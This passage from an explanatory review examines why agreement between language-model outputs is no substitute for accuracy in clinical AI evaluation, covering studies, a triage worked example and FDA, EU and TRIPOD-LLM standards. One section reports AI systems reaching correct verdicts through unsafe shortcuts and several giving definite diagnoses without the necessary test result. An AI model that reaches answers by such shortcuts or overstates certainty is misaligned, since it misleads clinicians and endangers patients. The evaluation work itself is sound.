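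The measure's definition therefore builds in a negative link between consistency and faithfulness, so the reported correlation of −0.47 is weak evidence that stable answers depend on shortcuts. The same problem affects the finding that explanations were less faithful for right answers than for wrong ones (0.21 compared with 0.40), because models tend to give more stable answers to the questions they get right.

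Easy questions also often contain several clues to the same answer. If a patient has crushing chest pain, an ECG typical of a heart attack and a raised troponin, removing any one of these findings should not change the diagnosis. The measure would count all three as irrelevant, although a good doctor would use them all.

The paper concludes that models can agree on an answer without sharing the reasons for it, but this claim has a similar weakness. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, while the overlap between the concepts they named averaged only 0.088, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. But repeated runs of a single model overlapped just as little, with averages between 0.03 and 0.14. MiniMax and MedGemma overlapped slightly more with each other (0.09) than either did with itself across runs. Models probably describe the same finding in different words each time,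 so these figures cannot show whether two models reason differently.

### Right verdicts reached by unsafe shortcuts

Chatrath and colleagues measured the quality of an investigation more directly, from the log of what each system looked up and calculated. For each type of case, clinicians listed shortcuts a system must not take, such as treating the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. The researchers then recalculated accuracy on all 750 cases, counting a correct verdict only if the system had taken none of these shortcuts.

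Consistency would hardly have distinguished GPT-5.5 from Gemini 3.1 Pro, since each gave three matching verdicts on about 77% of cases in the repeated runs. Their accuracy on the full set was also fairly close (76.1% and 72.7%), but excluding the shortcuts lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 4.8 points and Gemini's by 14.8. Language models graded the logs, with GPT-5.5 as the main grader, which might have helped its own score. A panel of five graders gave similar overall scores, so this probably does not explain the whole difference.

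One patient with liver failure had fluid in the abdomen, which can become infected. Nobody had tested the fluid, so the right verdict was "not enough data". Thirteen of the 16 systems in the full comparison gave a definite answer anyway, and seven of them ruled out infection, which only the missing test could have done. A second run with the same verdict would have made this mistake look more trustworthy, whereas the log shows that the system had no test result.

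## How should agreement be used and reported beside accuracy?

Disagreement between two models gives a clinician good reason to review a case, but agreement is a much weaker reason to skip that review. In a formal evaluation, agreement is useful only if the report also shows how many of the matching outputs were right and how serious the errors were.

### Which errors does disagreement catch?

Suppose two models are each wrong on 200 of 1,000 cases. As in the earlier example with partly shared errors, they give the same wrong answer on 60 cases and disagree on 240. A hospital acts on the first model's output but sends the 240 disagreements to a clinician. Those cases contain 140 of the first model's 200 errors. The other 60 errors are among the 760 cases on which the models agree, so the hospital gets no warning of them.

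Reviewing the discordant cases is a good use of the clinician's time. The first model is wrong on 58% of these 240 cases, or about 140, while 240 cases picked at random would contain only about 48 of its errors. If the clinician corrects every error in the discordant cases, accuracy rises from 80% to 94%. But at five minutes per case, the reviews take 20 hours, and in 100 cases the clinician only confirms the first model's answer.

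The hospital could reduce this burden by choosing a second model that disagrees with the first less often, but that model might simply share more of the first one's errors. If the two models' errors were independent, the hospital would have 350 cases to review, but the reviews would expose 190 of the 200 errors.

Adding the second model could also make the 60 shared errors more harmful, because clinicians may check an output less carefully when the models agree. If clinicians correct all 140 errors in the discordant cases but accept every output on which the models agree, they catch 70% of the first model's errors. Patients would then be less safe than before if clinicians used to catch 80% by reading every output carefully.

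Some patients can't wait for a review. If one model assigns the woman with chest pain to level 2 and the other to level 4, staff can use the more urgent level, 2, until a clinician has seen her. This rule does not help the woman with the sealed ulcer, since restarting her blood thinner and waiting are both risky.

### Can a model flag its own errors?

A hospital with only one model can run it several times and send a clinician the cases where its answers vary. Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues tested this in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering* (2026), using open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers. They asked each question ten times and used entropy to measure how much the answers varied.

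| Question set | Subject | Wrong answers varied more than right ones | Accuracy gained by withholding the least stable half |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | Long patient records | 73% | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ | Biomedical research | 69% | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 58% | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Where emergency patients went next | 56% | 4.3 points |

The third column is based on random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so guessing would give 50%. Variation was a fairly useful warning of wrong answers on the first two sets but barely better than guessing on the last, which is the closest of the four to a triage decision.

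The difference depends on whether the models repeat their mistakes. On LongHealth, average self-agreement was 0.94 for right answers and 0.77 for wrong ones, where 1 means all the answers matched. On MIMIC-IV-ED the figures were 0.83 and 0.79, so the models repeated wrong answers almost as reliably as right ones. One possible reason is that a hospital's decision to admit someone can depend on facts missing from the record, such as whether anyone is at home to look after them. A model without those facts would give the same wrong answer every time.

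Withholding half of the answers also leaves clinicians with a lot of work. Suppose a model is right on 70% of 1,000 emergency cases. With a gain of 4.3 points, it would be right on 74.3% of the 500 it answers, and clinicians would have to handle the other 500 themselves. The answered cases would still contain about 129 of the model's 300 errors, compared with 150 if the hospital had withheld 500 cases at random. With the LongHealth gain, they would contain 99 errors.

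Prompting the models to be more careful did not reliably improve results. Eryılmaz and colleagues compared 12 prompting techniques, ranging from a direct question to several rounds of self-checking. Of 176 comparisons with the baseline, 52 showed a significant improvement and 54 a significant decline. They recommend using disagreement between runs as a filter but "never as a certificate of correctness", because it misses confident errors that a model repeats across runs.

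### What does a majority vote hide?

Developers often use repeated runs to take a majority vote instead. Eryılmaz and colleagues found that a vote over ten answers changed accuracy by only 0.15 points. Voting also discards the disagreement between runs, which was more useful than the vote.

Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, used a majority vote over three runs. They gave GPT-5.4 Thinking the relevant guidelines and written summaries of 30 patients who had had surgery for pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer at a German hospital. The model recommended further treatment for each patient in three sessions on different days. A surgical oncologist then compared both the majority recommendation and the hospital tumour board's decision with the German guidelines.

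The vote and the board each matched the guidelines fully in 21 of the 30 cases, but not in the same 21. The published totals imply this split:

| | Board matched the guidelines | Board deviated |
|---|---|---|
| Vote matched the guidelines | 17 | 4 |
| Vote deviated | 4 | 5 |

The majority vote did slightly worse than a typical single run. Of the majority recommendations, 70% matched the guidelines, compared with 67 of the 90 individual outputs (74%). In at least four of the nine cases where the majority recommendation deviated from the guidelines, one of the three runs had matched them, because three deviations in each case would total 27 and the whole study had only 23. With 30 patients, the difference in match rates could easily be chance, but the study gives no sign that voting helped.

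The outvoted runs were probably concentrated in the ten bowel cancer cases. The vote deviated from the guidelines in five of these, and the reported rates imply that a run matching the guidelines was outvoted in at least four of the five. Bowel cancer guidelines leave more to the doctor's discretion than the others, for example by allowing either chemotherapy or surveillance for some patients. Krollmann and colleagues warn that a two-to-one vote can hide a reasonable minority recommendation that a real board would have discussed.

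They also repeated the exercise with European and American guidelines. Across all three sets, the runs agreed completely in 61 of 90 combinations of patient and guideline. A clinician who saw only the majority recommendation would not know about the variation in the other 29. It would be better for the software to show how the runs split and what each one recommended.

The study also shows why a report should describe errors as well as count them. Five of the vote's nine deviations were major, meaning they changed the main treatment rather than a detail such as its duration. But the board had followed the guidelines in only one of those five cases, so some of the other four may have been reasonable decisions about unusual patients. Of the 14 major deviations among individual runs, six recommended too much treatment, six recommended too little and two gave no clear recommendation.

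### What does a reader need in order to check the results?

A reader first needs to know exactly what the researchers tested. For a full system, this means the version of the base model, the instructions, the documents available for retrieval, the settings and the dates of the runs. McKinney and colleagues recommend locking the model version for the whole study. They also suggest sending each case as a separate request, so that the model cannot carry over information from an earlier patient.

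Researchers should give every system the same cases and run each system several times to measure, as a baseline, how often it disagrees with itself. Publishing the result for each case, not only the totals, lets readers count the discordant cases and apply McNemar's test. Without case-level results, readers can often only work out limits on that number, as with the tumour-board votes.

Each figure also needs a confidence interval. McKinney and colleagues describe a common method called bootstrapping, which draws cases at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result many times. The middle 95% of these results gives a 95% confidence interval. If each patient was run three times, the procedure should draw patients, not individual runs, because three runs on one patient give little information about other patients. The 90 outputs in the tumour-board study come from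 only 30 people. The vote matched the guidelines for 70% of them, with an interval of roughly 50% to 85%.

Researchers should also decide in advance what results are acceptable. Otherwise, a developer whose system turns out to be consistent but inaccurate can present consistency as the main result.

### Two systems with equal agreement

The most useful part of such a report would be a table that separates cases where the outputs matched and were right, matched and were wrong, or differed. The invented example below compares two triage systems on the same 1,000 patients. In each system, a main model sets the urgency level and a second model checks it. If the two disagree, a clinician reviews the case. A serious error means that the main model assigns level 3, 4 or 5 to a patient who needs level 1 or 2.

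| Cases | System X | Serious errors in X | System Y | Serious errors in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed and right | 860 | 0 | 820 | 0 |
| Agreed and wrong | 40 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Discordant, main model right | 40 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Discordant, main model wrong | 60 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 20 |

In both systems, the two models agree 90% of the time. The main models are also equally accurate (90%) and make the same number of serious errors. A report with only these three figures would make the systems look equally safe.

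System X is safer in use than system Y. If clinicians correct every error in the discordant cases, system X is left with 40 errors, 4 of them serious, and system Y with 80 errors, 16 of them serious. System Y is left with more because its second model mostly repeats the main model's mistakes. Both systems require 100 reviews, but most of system Y's reviews are of cases its main model got right.

The 95% confidence intervals for the serious errors that remain are about 1 to 10 per 1,000 patients for system X and 9 to 26 for system Y. Both systems were tested on the same patients, so McNemar's test can compare them. Its p-value is at most 0.012, however much the two sets of errors overlap. A test on 100 patients could not have shown this difference. Even if it had found no serious errors, the 95% confidence interval would have extended to 36 per 1,000.

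The table shows counts of serious errors because a single weighted score would depend on who chose the weights. A fuller version would have a row for each kind of error, including unnecessary emergency care.

Filling in the table requires reference answers for the 900 agreed cases as well as the 100 discordant ones, so most of the work is in checking the agreed cases. A developer could check a random sample of them instead. If 18 of 200 sampled cases were wrong, the estimate for all 900 would be 81, with a confidence interval of about 50 to 125. But the sample would contain only three or four of system Y's 16 serious errors, too few to estimate their rate well. The developer would need a larger sample, or extra checks on patients to whom both models gave a low urgency level.

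### Do official standards accept agreement instead of accuracy?

None of the main official or reporting standards accepts agreement as a substitute for accuracy. They treat consistency as an additional property, and some call for it only in certain circumstances.

Once it applies, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to be suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack. They will also have to perform consistently in these respects for as long as they are in use. Consistency here means steady performance, so a system that reliably repeats a wrong answer would not meet the requirement. The instructions for use will have to state how accurate the system is.

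The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), FDA describes what companies should submit when they want to sell such software, including an evaluation of repeatability and reproducibility "when feasible, and appropriate". Repeatability usually means getting the same result under the same conditions, and reproducibility means getting it when conditions such as the operator or the site change. FDA says these studies help it understand how uncertain a device's outputs are.

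Under the draft, companies should report on correctness in much more detail. They should explain how they established the reference answers, how uncertain those answers are and, if clinicians supplied them, how much the clinicians varied. They should also set success criteria in advance, report results for subgroups of patients, and describe any difference between the version they tested and the version they release. For some devices, FDA would also look at whether clinicians perform at least as well with the device as without it. A study making that comparison could show whether matching outputs make clinicians careless.

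The draft is not binding and is labelled "Not for implementation". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the FDA's top priorities for the following 12 months included finalising this draft and writing one on generative AI, the category that includes language models.

On 18 August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on that subject, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with comments due by 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so it creates no requirements, but it gives some idea of what the agency is considering.

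According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, the FDA's discussion paper proposes ten elements for testing a device before it goes on sale. One is robustness, reliability and reproducibility, which testers would examine with repeated runs, paraphrases, reordered input and long conversations. Clinical knowledge and recognizing emergencies are separate elements. Testers would look for unnecessary escalation as well as missed emergencies, so a program that sent every patient to the emergency department would do badly.

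Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, interprets the FDA's paper as creating no separate standard of evidence for generative AI and notes that manufacturers must evaluate the finished device, not just the base model. Evidence that two base models agree when tested on their own would therefore not be enough.

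Agreement could become more important after a device is on sale. One question in the discussion paper is whether the agency could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly supports this idea and has proposed rerunning a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes to a base model. Comparing each night's outputs with the previous night's would take less work and would catch many such changes, but it would not show whether the device had improved or worsened. The discussion paper's monitoring methods include repeating the original tests against their original thresholds and having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, both of which involve judging whether the outputs are right.

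For published research, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of what studies should report. The items include the model's name and version, the settings and, for company-hosted models, the date of the runs. For tasks such as answering questions in free text or writing summaries, the checklist lists consistency as one measure of quality, alongside relevance, accuracy and errors compared with a gold standard.

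The checklist covers what a study should report, and Gallifant and colleagues state that it is not a tool for appraising quality. A study could follow it perfectly and still report a system that is 99% consistent and 40% accurate. The paper also describes the checklist as a living document, with an expert panel meeting every three months to consider changes, so researchers should check for a newer version.

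Taken literally, the version of the checklist published in January 2025 would let a hospital report a live trial of a triage system without saying whether the system would give the same patient the same urgency level twice. The item that lists consistency beside accuracy does not cover systems that only assign a category, such as an urgency level. Another item mentions output consistency when describing how researchers developed their prompts, but it does not cover studies of systems in live clinical use.
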